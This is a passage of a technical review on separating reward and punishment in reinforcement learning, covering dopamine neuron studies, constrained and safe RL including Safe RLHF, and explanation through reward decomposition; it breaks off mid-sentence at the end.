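Learning a separate distribution in each channel does not solve the problem either. Suppose option E brings +10 and −10 together half the time and nothing otherwise. Its gains and losses each have the same distribution as A's, but its net return is always 0. To tell all five options apart, an agent has to learn which gains and losses occur together. The method in the 2021 work on multi-dimensional reward functions does this by learning a joint distribution over several sources of reward.

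### Dopamine neurons in mice

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that dopamine neurons differ in optimism in this way. They reanalysed recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice, where earlier researchers had used light to identify the dopamine neurons.

In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, chosen at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If all 40 neurons shared one prediction, they would all switch from a dip in firing to a burst at about the same amount. Instead, some switched between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. After a reward of 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it.

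These differences were not just noise, because each neuron's switching point, or reversal point, in one half of the trials predicted the one in the other half, with a correlation of 0.58. The neurons also varied within a single mouse. In the mouse with the most recordings, six of the 16 neurons fired more in response to 5 μl and five fired less.

Distributional learning predicts more specifically that neurons with higher reversal points should respond relatively more strongly to positive errors. Dabney and colleagues measured how steeply each neuron's firing changed above and below its reversal point, and found this relationship. They then treated the neurons as a set of expectiles and searched for the reward distribution that fitted them best. The distribution they found had several peaks, in roughly the same places as those of the actual rewards. The same method did not recover the distribution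 from simulated neurons that shared a prediction.

In a second task, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Some neurons, called optimistic, responded to the 50% odour almost as they did to the 90% one. Others, called pessimistic, responded to it almost as they did to the 10% one. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, when chance alone would produce about three in total. A fourth odour signalled a puff of air, which mice dislike, but this analysis covered only the water odours, so the code that Dabney and colleagues found is for larger and smaller rewards.

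Dopamine neurons may differ in time horizon as well as optimism. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones* describes research in which some neurons specialised in immediate rewards and others in delayed ones, so the population represented both the size and timing of future rewards.

### Other explanations for the same neurons

Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, explain the mouse recordings by efficient coding, the idea that neurons convey as much information as possible with a limited number of spikes. In the most efficient population, the neurons' sensitive ranges are spread across the rewards the animal receives. This spread gives the neurons different reversal points, so the explanation does not require different learning rates.

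The efficient code also explains why reversal points and asymmetry go together. Each neuron has an S-shaped response curve. Neurons with low reversal points also have low maximum firing rates, so their resting rate is already high on the curve and a good result can raise it only a little. Neurons with high reversal points have higher maximum rates, so good results can raise their firing more.

Schütt and colleagues also found that, among 39 of the neurons, those with higher reversal points had higher maximum firing rates (a correlation of 0.64) and shallower response curves (a correlation of −0.55 with slope). Efficient coding predicts both patterns, neither of which follows from the basic distributional model. Efficient coding also fits recordings from two monkeys that received rewards from two distributions with the same average. In 31 of 40 neurons, the response curve was steeper when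 the rewards clustered around the middle than when they were spread evenly.

The two theories are partly compatible. Schütt and colleagues' rule for positioning neurons along the range of rewards closely resembles the distributional learning rule, and they suggest extending that rule to adjust the curves as well. Their results weaken the argument that asymmetric responses must reflect asymmetric learning, but the population would still carry information about the distribution. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that the asymmetry could also arise from how neurons rescale rewards before they calculate the error.

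Some researchers doubt that dopamine signals prediction errors, and The Transmitter describes a debate over whether to revise the theory or discard it. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports new support for the theory from an experiment in which researchers replaced mice's water rewards with light stimulation of dopamine axons. Separate channels and distributional predictors both learn from prediction errors, so this result does not favour either.

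### Learning rates in monkey prefrontal cortex

The mouse study measured how strongly neurons responded to errors, but not how much the predictions changed afterwards. In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024), Muller, Butler and colleagues tested both in existing recordings from macaque monkeys.

In the first dataset, two monkeys chose between pictures that signalled different chances of a reward. Muller and colleagues focused on the anterior cingulate cortex, where 41 of 213 neurons behaved like prediction errors. The neurons' reversal points were consistent between halves of the data (a correlation of 0.44) and between two sets of pictures (0.41), so the differences between neurons did not come from a preference for particular images. Asymmetry in the response to the outcome predicted the reversal point measured earlier in the trial, with a correlation of 0.41.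 This relationship is loose and accounts for about 17% of the variation between neurons.

The reversal points were also estimated less directly than those in mice. Many cortical neurons fire more after any reward cue, so Muller and colleagues measured each neuron's response relative to its own average instead of its resting rate.

The second dataset came from two other monkeys, in a task where the value of each picture changed every five to nine trials. An optimistic neuron should update its prediction faster after a good surprise than after a bad one. Muller and colleagues fitted four models to 94 neurons and tested them on held-out data. The best model let each neuron have different learning rates and response strengths for positive and negative errors. In a stricter selection of 33 neurons, the asymmetry in learning was consistent between halves of the data (correlation 0.62).

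This is better evidence for distributional learning than varied responses alone, because efficient coding of a fixed set of rewards does not require neurons to learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises. But Muller and colleagues found little evidence for distributional coding in the other regions they examined, possibly because fewer neurons there signalled prediction errors.

### Opposite ends of the distribution in the striatum

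The striatum's Go and NoGo pathways could each represent a different part of the reward distribution. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that D1 neurons, in the Go pathway, mainly encode the upper end of the distribution, while D2 neurons, in the NoGo pathway, mainly encode the lower end.

In the 2024 preprint by Lowet and colleagues, mice learned that two odours led to no water, two to 4 μl, and two to either 2 or 6 μl with equal probability. The four rewarded odours had the same average reward, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of each. Differences in neural activity between the odours with fixed and variable rewards were therefore unlikely to reflect a preference for either kind.

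The researchers recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. Patterns of activity were more alike for two odours with the same reward distribution than for two with the same average reward but different spreads. A program trained on this activity to distinguish one fixed-reward odour from one variable-reward odour also distinguished the other such pair better than chance. However, this information was in the combined activity of the population. Fewer individual neurons tracked the spread than the researchers would have expected from responses to the odours alone.

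To test whether dopamine was necessary, researchers destroyed many of the dopamine neurons supplying one side of the striatum in five mice before training. The lesioned side still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours, but it was worse than the intact side at distinguishing odours that predicted fixed rewards from those that predicted variable ones. The lesioned side may still have encoded average reward because some dopamine neurons survived, or because the other side of the brain supplied that information.

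The team then imaged 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons, in four mice each. In D1 neurons, activity for the unrewarded odours differed more from activity for the variable odours than from activity for the fixed odours. In D2 neurons, it differed more from activity for the fixed odours. This fits distributional learning, because an optimistic predictor values the variable reward above 4 and a pessimistic one below 4.

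But two channels could produce the same pattern if the zero point moved to the average reward in the task. If the three kinds of odour are equally common, that average is 2.67 μl. Subtracting it from each reward before dividing by sign gives these values:

| Odour | Optimistic predictor | Pessimistic predictor | Q+ | Q− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No water | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |
| 4 μl | 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
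| 2 or 6 μl | 4.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | −0.33 |

Here the predictors again give one kind of error double weight. In the optimistic predictor and Q+, the variable odour is further from no water than the fixed odour is, and in the pessimistic predictor and Q− it is closer. With a fixed zero point, both rewarded odours would have a Q+ of 4 and a Q− of 0, so the result is evidence against channels with a fixed zero point but not against channels whose zero point moves.

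It also counts against the simplest model of average and spread, in which the NoGo weight grows with variability. That weight would be close to zero for both no water and a guaranteed 4 μl, and higher for the variable reward, so D2 neurons' activity for the variable odour should be the furthest from their activity for the no-water odour. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* builds on this simpler model.

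In the final experiment, the researchers used light to excite D1 or D2 neurons in 12 mice and to inhibit them in 13 others, just before the water arrived. The two types of neuron had opposite effects on licking, as expected of Go and NoGo pathways. The distributional model also predicted how the effects varied between odours. For example, inhibiting D2 neurons increased licking more for rewarded odours than for unrewarded ones. However, the researchers compared this model only with other kinds of distributional code, not with a model that has separate channels for gains and losses. The mice also licked equally for fixed and variable rewards, so the experiment does not show that they use information about spread to make decisions.

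### Whether one circuit could do both

The range of reversal points is the best evidence for distributional learning. A single gain channel, even with a moving zero point, has one prediction for each cue, so it does not explain why neurons in the same mouse respond to the same reward in opposite ways. The different learning rates in monkeys also support distributional learning.

Human choices also provide some support. In *The Experience-Experience Gap*, Rosenberg and Eldar (2025) asked people to estimate the value of options they had experienced and to choose between them. People's preferences diverged from their own estimates only when the task made it easy to learn the distribution of outcomes. Rosenberg and Eldar suggest that people who know the possible outcomes can judge each one separately before combining them. An agent that stores only the average gain and average loss cannot do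 this.

Separate channels better explain behaviour that depends on where a return came from, such as people's partial ability to ignore punishment when told to seek reward. However, memory for the outcomes could also explain this ability. The brain scans that show gain and loss errors in different parts of the striatum are ambiguous too, because those parts could instead differ in optimism. Optimism did vary by location in the monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, where neurons nearer the front were more optimistic.

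A circuit could combine the schemes. One set of predictors could learn the distribution of gains and another the distribution of losses, with optimism varying within each set. This would explain both the varied reward responses and the ability to ignore one kind of outcome, but the circuit would still not distinguish option A from option E.

What the predictors learn also depends on whether they share an error. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, simulated D1 and D2 values that learned from either separate errors or one shared error. The D1 value learned three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones, and the D2 value did the opposite. When the reward is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the D1 value settles at 1.25 and the D2 value at 0.75 if their errors are separate. With a shared error, the sum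 of the values settles at the average reward, 1, but the D1 value keeps rising and the D2 value keeps falling unless both decay. Kato and Morita propose that decay differs between regions of the striatum, so different regions could use different versions of the algorithm. Both values predict the same reward, so the model combines two kinds of distributional learning and doesn't include a loss channel.

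Separate errors require optimistic dopamine neurons to connect mainly with optimistic predictors. Lowet and colleagues report in their review that some mixing between neighbours does no harm if the neurons are arranged by optimism. But *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025) attributes distributional learning to widely connected neurons, so the wiring may be less orderly than the simplest model assumes.

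An experiment could test for both schemes by giving mice water and air puffs in the combinations of options A to D, with the amounts adjusted so that one puff cancels one drink. Neurons that represent the distribution of net returns should respond differently to A and B but identically to C and D. Neurons in a gain or loss channel should show the opposite pattern. If the same circuit contained neurons of both kinds, it would be using both schemes.

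## What separate channels add to risk sensitivity and safety

Risk sensitivity and safety are different properties, though supporters of separate gain and loss channels often describe their agents as both more sensitive to risk and safer. An agent is risk-averse if it accepts a lower average return to make the return more predictable, and it is safe if it causes little harm. A robot that prefers a guaranteed minor collision to a small chance of a serious one may be risk-averse, but it still has a collision on every run.

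### Loss aversion

Suppose an agent doubles the weight of losses and scores each option by Q+ + 2Q−. An even chance of +10 or −10 has a Q+ of 5 and a Q− of −5, so it scores −5 and the agent turns it down. But the agent is indifferent between a sure gain of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, because both have a Q+ of 5 and a Q− of 0. It is also indifferent between a sure loss of 5 and an even chance of losing 10 or nothing, because both score −10.

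Economists call this loss aversion. On a graph of what each outcome is worth to the agent, the line has a slope of 1 for gains and 2 for losses, with a kink at zero. It is straight on either side, so the spread of a gamble affects the agent only if the outcomes fall on both sides of zero. A scalar agent gets the same kink if the designer doubles every negative reward.

In a task with several steps, the agent weights each outcome separately instead of weighting the total. If an action always brings +10 and then −10, its total is 0 and it carries no risk. Without discounting, the agent scores it 10 − 20 = −10, which is worse than its score for the real gamble. The same agent would refuse a task that always brings −1 on each of ten steps and then +15, because it scores the task 15 − 20 = −5 even though the total is +5.

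*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) reviews measures of risk that apply to the total return. One subtracts a multiple of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) from the average return. Another, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst half.

| Option | Average | Losses doubled | Average minus 0.1 × variance | Average of the worst half |
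|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −10, with equal chances | 0 | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 or 10, with equal chances | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| +10 and then −10, every time | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures favour the sure 5 over the gamble, and neither penalises gains and losses that always cancel out. Mahajan points out that variance treats good surprises the same as bad ones, which makes conditional value at risk more suitable for safety. An agent cannot calculate either measure from Q+ and Q− alone, since the sure 5 and the gamble have the same pair of values. It also needs a record of the spread, such as the one that optimistic and pessimistic predictors provide in distributional learning.

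### A limit on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning deals with safety more directly. The agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected harm below a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over possible runs, c is the cost of each step and d is the limit. Costs are positive, so if they record the same events as the loss channel, the expected cost is −Q−. The limit then requires Q− to be at least −d.

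A common method has the agent maximise reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts the multiplier λ (lambda) as it learns:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d))

C is the expected cost of the current policy, and β sets the size of each adjustment to the multiplier. The multiplier rises while C is above the limit and falls while C is below it.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route worth 10 per run, with a collision on 10% of runs, or a slow route worth 6 with no collisions. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the limit is an average cost of 0.05 per run, or one collision in 20 runs. The robot starts with λ = 0 and takes the fast route. Its average cost of 0.1 exceeds the limit by 0.05, so with β = 100 the multiplier rises by 5 at each update. Once λ passes 40, the slow route has the higher score and the robot switches to it. The cost then drops to zero and λ falls. Over time the robot takes each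 route about half the time, for an average reward of 8 and a collision on 5% of runs.

No fixed weight reliably produces this result. The robot always takes the fast route if the weight is below 40 and the slow one if it is above 40. At exactly 40 the routes tie, and nothing keeps the robot within the limit. The effect of a fixed weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubles every reward, a robot with a weight of 50 switches from the slow route to the fast one, but the meaning of a limit of one collision in 20 runs doesn't change.

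However, the designer has to know what limit is realistic. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, note that it is hard to say in advance how much motor effort a robot will need for a task. A limit on the average penalty also permits rare disasters, because one collision every 20 runs with a penalty of 1 adds as much to the average as one collision every 20,000 runs with a penalty of 1,000.

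The agent needs a separate estimate of cost to compare with the limit, but it does not need a full loss channel. In the delivery example, the robot could adjust λ using just a count of recent collisions, and learn a single value for reward minus λ times cost.

### Why the limit needs same-policy evaluation

The limit applies to the harm that the agent's own policy will cause, so the cost estimate has to describe that policy. In the earlier cliff example, the agent never slips, but the worst-case loss is −0.9 for the route along the edge and −0.729 for the detour. With a limit of 0.05, an agent using these estimates would reject both routes, although it would not fall on either. The best-case loss is 0 for both routes, and it would still be 0 for a careless agent that fell on one run in ten. Only same-policy evaluation would show that the agent that never slips meets the limit and the careless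 one exceeds it.

### Harm during early learning

Neither a loss channel nor a limit protects the agent at the start of learning. The delivery robot exceeds its limit the whole time λ climbs from 0 to 40. If its cost estimates start at zero, it also has to collide before it learns that the fast route is dangerous. A constrained agent that adjusts its multiplier from experience therefore learns from its failures, as reward-punishment methods do, so the contrast Wang and Uchibe draw between them is less sharp.

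To avoid its first accident, an agent needs information from outside its own experience. Mahajan's review includes demonstrations, advice from a teacher and pessimistic starting values, the last of which resemble animals' fear of unfamiliar things. A divided agent could start every untried action with a Q+ of 0 and a Q− of −1, but under the conditions of the equivalence result, a scalar agent that starts at −1 would behave identically.

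Engineers can stop a robot as well as penalize it. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a real robot arm to insert a peg into a hole, they penalized force on its wrist and ended any attempt in which the force passed a threshold, to protect the hardware.

### The trade-off between safety and efficiency

Caution can make learning slower. Mahajan studied this trade-off with a two-system model. The instrumental system learns the consequences of actions and combines rewards and punishments into one value. The Pavlovian system, which represents automatic fear responses, learns how much punishment to expect in each place and pushes the agent to withdraw. A weight, ω, sets how much influence fear has. The model adds a punishment channel to a scalar agent instead of splitting the reward between two channels.

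In a simulated grid, the agent received 1 for reaching a goal and −0.1 for entering a painful square. Over 1,000 runs, raising the agent's level of fear, ω, to as much as 0.5 reduced pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both pain and steps because it lost track of the goal and each run ended only when it got there.

Too much fear can also keep an agent from learning the value of a larger reward. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, but the right route included pain of at least 0.5. The right arm was slightly better after discounting, and an agent without fear reached the two goals about equally often. Agents with more fear rarely went right, so the value of the larger reward hardly spread back along that route.

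Mahajan's solution was to let ω follow the average size of recent prediction errors, so that the agent was cautious when outcomes were uncertain and less so once it could predict them. In the grid, this agent incurred almost as little pain as the one with a fixed ω of 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 rather than zero because 10% of moves went in the wrong direction, which kept causing prediction errors.

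These simulations vary the amount of fear, so they do not show whether the agent needs a separate system for it. A scalar agent might do as well with a penalty that shrinks as outcomes become more predictable, and Mahajan accepts that a single system using conditional value at risk could explore about as safely. Recent prediction errors also give poor warning of rare accidents, since they can stay small until just before one happens.

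Mahajan also tested the idea on 28 people in virtual reality. They chose whether to touch a jellyfish or pull back, and either choice could bring a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, shocks were random in the first half of the 240 trials, but in the second half the correct choice avoided them 80% of the time. Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant fear bias, but a model in which fear changed with uncertainty fit the choices better than one with constant fear. The evidence for flexible fear therefore depends on the models. The only possible outcomes were a shock or no shock, so the experiment does not show how people trade safety against reward.

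### Punishment and pain signals in a robot arm

Adding a punishment can increase harm while a single-value agent is learning. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) simulated a robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*. The arm received a reward of 10 when its hand came within 10 mm of a target. They treated the outer 10% of each joint's range as potentially damaging.

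In one condition, they added a punishment of up to 0.1 to the reward when a joint was in this zone. In another, they instead gave the network extra inputs that showed how close each joint was to its limit. They call these inputs nociceptive, after the nerves that detect injury.

Compared with reward alone, punishment increased the total positioning error during learning by 44% and potential damage by almost 50%. After training, the differences were not significant. With the nociceptive inputs, error and potential damage during learning were much lower than with punishment and about the same as with reward alone. After training, the average error was 31% lower with these inputs than with reward alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

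Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that adding reward and punishment together creates ambiguity, since a reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10. This could not have happened in their experiments, because the reward was 10 and the largest punishment was 0.1. A total near 10 always meant success, and a total of zero or less always meant failure. They also did not test an agent that predicts reward and punishment separately.

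The learning rule may be a better explanation. The network that chooses moves learns only when a result is better than predicted, and it then makes at least one update, however small the improvement. At the start of training in the punishment condition, an error of +10 leads to five updates and an error of +0.1 leads to one. Escaping a tiny punishment therefore has a fifth of the effect of reaching the target, although it is worth only a hundredth as much.

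*The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, tested four formulas for the punishment. All four slowed learning, with total errors 16% to 71% higher than with reward alone, but performance after training was similar.

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Balkenius and Winberg that did use a separate punishment module. The module suppressed actions that had led to bad outcomes, and the agent needed fewer steps to solve mazes. But the modules also received different information about the maze, which may have contributed to the improvement.

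### A pain penalty for a robot hand

Abdolmaleki and colleagues gave each objective its own value network and evaluated all of them for the robot's current policy. Their method replaces fixed weights with a limit, set by the designer, on how far each objective can change the policy in one update, so the scale of the rewards no longer matters. In a simple task with three actions, they multiplied one objective's rewards by 20. An agent with fixed weights then favoured that objective even when its weights were supposed to favour the other, while the new method's choices stayed the same.

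One study tested a new method on a simulated five-fingered hand, which received a reward of 1 for pressing a block hard enough or turning a dial to a target, and a "pain" penalty for high-speed collisions. The study trained policies with many different settings and measured their hypervolume, a score that is higher when the policies offer better combinations of task reward and low pain. The new method scored 16.4 for the block and 15.4 for the dial, compared with 16.2 and 14.4 for fixed weights. If avoiding pain had too much influence, the hand learned not to move at all.

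Both methods used separate value networks, so this comparison measures the benefit of the new way of combining them. Another experiment tested the separation itself on a simulated humanoid that had to run fast without using much energy. Both agents used fixed weights for speed and energy, but one had a separate value network for each, while the other had a single network for the weighted total. The single-network agent earned similar rewards for speed but incurred twice the energy penalty, and its hypervolume was less than a tenth as large.

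The two agents would have learned the same totals if their values had been stored in tables, so the advantage must come from how neural networks learn. Splitting the channels does not guarantee this advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a straightforward split made their agent worse.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

Developers of language models have also used separate measures of benefit and harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives only one score, people have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement.

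Dai and colleagues asked people to judge the two separately in *Safe RLHF* (2023). A reward model learned from the helpfulness judgements and a cost model from the harmlessness judgements. If two answers have costs c₁ and c₂, the cost model estimates the probability that people will find the first more harmful as

1 / (1 + exp(c₂ − c₁))

Adding 5 to both costs leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show the cost at which an answer becomes harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore also used labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. The cost model learned to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative ones, making zero the boundary between them.

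The language model then maximised reward with a limit on its average cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same approach and explains that the multiplier weights cost more heavily in the next update whenever average cost is over the limit.

If costs can be negative, very safe answers can make up for a harmful one. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0. A loss channel would count the safe answers as 0, so the average would be 0.5, which exceeds the limit.

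Several later methods change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that should hold with high probability, and tests this approach on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, another 2026 method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

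*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models to systems that handle images as well as text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that when two answers are both harmless, a comparison still forces the cost model to rate one as more harmful. It gives examples of safe answers that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF should reduce this problem, but evidently do not always prevent it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its own cost model on direct labels and uses a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier.

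A fixed penalty can still enforce a limit if it applies only to the cost above that limit. For the delivery robot, a penalty of 50 on the excess gives the fast route a score of 10 − 50 × 0.05 = 7.5 and the slow route a score of 6. Taking each route half the time gives the highest possible score, 8.

### Whether a single reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can all arise from maximising reward, which they define as a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents can maximise reward, but argue that the reward should have several components.

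Silver and colleagues' case depends partly on their claim that one number can express weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two goals. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always totals 4 and at least one of the extreme plans totals 5 or more, so a weighted sum never picks the balanced plan. An agent that maximises the lower of its two scores does pick it.

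This objection applies more to weighted sums than to single rewards. A designer could give the agent a single reward at the end of the run, equal to the lower of the two totals, as long as the agent's state includes both running totals. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single number cannot represent some strict priorities, although a large enough penalty can sometimes have the same effect.

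Silver and colleagues also prefer a single reward because they consider it the general problem, whose solution will cover special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. But an agent with several rewards still has to rank its actions, and Mahajan, who favours separate values, accepts that the final choice requires a single number.

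The two sides also disagree about how agents adapt. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent learns to generalise by maximising reward in a complex environment. Vamplew and colleagues object that if the reward changes sharply, an agent that has seen only its current reward has no basis for adapting. An agent that has learned about each component of the reward can adjust almost immediately. This is the practical advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues noted, and it has the same limits.

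Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward may be enough for knowledge, imitation and basic language, but doubt that it can explain the full complexity of human language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They also argue that although evolution selects for reproduction, animals have many separate drives, and pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. A single reward could still accommodate several drives if it depended on the animal's current hunger and pain, but it is harder to reproduce a separate discount factor for each drive with one reward.

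Finally, they argue that a single reward would be a dangerous basis for artificial general intelligence even if it worked, because it makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley made the same case in a post on the forum LessWrong. The concern is reasonable, but splitting the reward does not help if the agent adds the parts back together. The agent needs a rule that stops gains from compensating for harm, such as a limit or a strict priority, and a measure of harm that includes the outcomes people want to prevent.

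## What separate channels reveal about an agent's choices

Even if an agent adds its predicted gains and losses to choose an action, its designers can inspect the two values separately. A total of 0 could mean that the agent predicts no gain or loss, or that it predicts a gain of 10 and a loss of 10. The decision is more sensitive to errors in the second case, because a 10% error in either estimate changes the total by 1.

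*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing agent that swerves. A single value does not show whether the agent swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash. The paper's method, reward decomposition, splits the reward into named parts and learns a value for each. The simplest version has one channel for gains and one for losses.

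The delivery robot's two routes have the same Q+, so its preference for the corridor comes entirely from the difference in collision risk.

### Explaining one choice

To compare two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the values of one from the values of the other, part by part. They call the result a reward difference explanation. Suppose a larger delivery robot has five named rewards and can go by the street or through the park:

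| Reward | Street | Park | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| Battery use | −3 | −7 | +4 |
| Noise | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Collisions | −8 | −1 | −7 |
| Wear | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | +3 |

A full list can overwhelm people when there are many rewards, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also look for the smallest set of differences that accounts for the preference:

1. Add up the street's disadvantages, which come to 7 + 1 = 8.
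2. Take its advantages from largest to smallest until they exceed 8. Deliveries alone give 6, and adding battery use gives 10.
3. Leave out the smaller of these two advantages, which leaves 6, and find the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than that. Collisions are enough, at 7.

The robot takes the street because the advantages in deliveries and battery use outweigh the extra collisions. The third step shows that the explanation must mention the battery, because deliveries alone would not make up for the collisions. It can omit noise and wear. With only two channels, the gain difference is +6 and the loss difference is −3, and the explanation needs both.

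*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard for software engineers that instead subtracts the worst action's value in each channel from the values of the others, leaving only the differences that can affect the choice. If every action had a Q− of about −100, this display would show almost nothing in the loss channel, even though the danger would be serious. The dashboard therefore shows the original values too.

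### When the values are a true forecast

Separate values predict what will happen only if every channel evaluates the policy the agent will follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this in a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 and a treasure chest worth 15. Reaching the treasure ended the run, but collecting the gold did not.

One of their agents used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, which values each part of the reward separately, as if the next action will be the best one for that part. In the square directly below the treasure, the agent moved right, into a wall, and stayed there until the run ended, collecting neither the gold nor the treasure. Hitting the wall seemed to keep both available. The agent was stuck in an attractor, like the agents that Laroche and colleagues studied.

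The separate values still helped the researchers find the fault, because the agent had added them up to choose its move. They correctly showed why the agent chose the wall, but were wrong about what it would collect. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses the same architecture and describes its values as faithful to the agent's decision-making. The values do reflect how the agent chooses, but they may not accurately predict what happens next.

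MaxPain has a similar problem. Labeling its −0.9 for the route along the cliff "expected pain" would be misleading, because the agent never falls. "Worst reachable outcome" would be accurate, but the gain and the loss would still come from different trajectories.

Evaluating every part under the same policy avoids the problem. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each part converges to its correct value under the best policy if the agent stores its values in a table and updates every part using the next action with the highest total value. Ordinary convergence proofs cover only the total, which could be correct even if the parts are wrong, because their errors could cancel out.

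An agent that simply adds reward and punishment values learned for the policy it follows behaves like a scalar agent, by the equivalence result. A designer cannot get both MaxPain's caution and an accurate forecast from the same two values. The agent could learn a second pair of values, based on the policy it follows, just for display. Those forecasts would be accurate, but they would not have determined the choice. Alternatively, the designer could use same-policy values and make the agent cautious through weights or a limit on harm. The explanation would then have to include those weights or that limit.

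### Whether people understand the agent better

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four targets the agent would attack, and then saw its choice.

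One group also saw bars showing the agent's values for six types of reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers combined the groups, people who saw reward bars also scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). Some of this benefit may come from the instructions, which described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Participants received credit for writing that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote this had seen the bars.

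The explanations did not clearly help people predict the agent's choices, and no group improved over the session. On three decisions, people given both explanations were the least accurate and people given neither were the most accurate. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the group with both had too much information.

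The bars also gave misleading forecasts. The agent had learned by Sarsa while making random moves, some of which hit friendly forts. After training, it stopped making random moves and attacked friends only when it had no other option, but the bars still showed large losses from friendly damage, often even for attacks on enemies. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this "paranoia". The values therefore give an accurate forecast only if they describe the policy the agent follows when people are watching, not the one it followed in training.

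Septon and colleagues found clearer benefits when they asked people about an agent's priorities. They showed 127 people a simulated car on a highway and 159 people a Pac-Man agent, and asked which of two rewards the agent prioritized. Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both tests. For a car that prioritized speed, people who saw bars for randomly chosen moments were right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for people who saw only videos. But the bars nearly displayed the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well.

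Bars may work better alongside other explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used similar cars and added videos of what would have happened if the car had taken its second-best action. Among 115 people, the average share of correct answers was:

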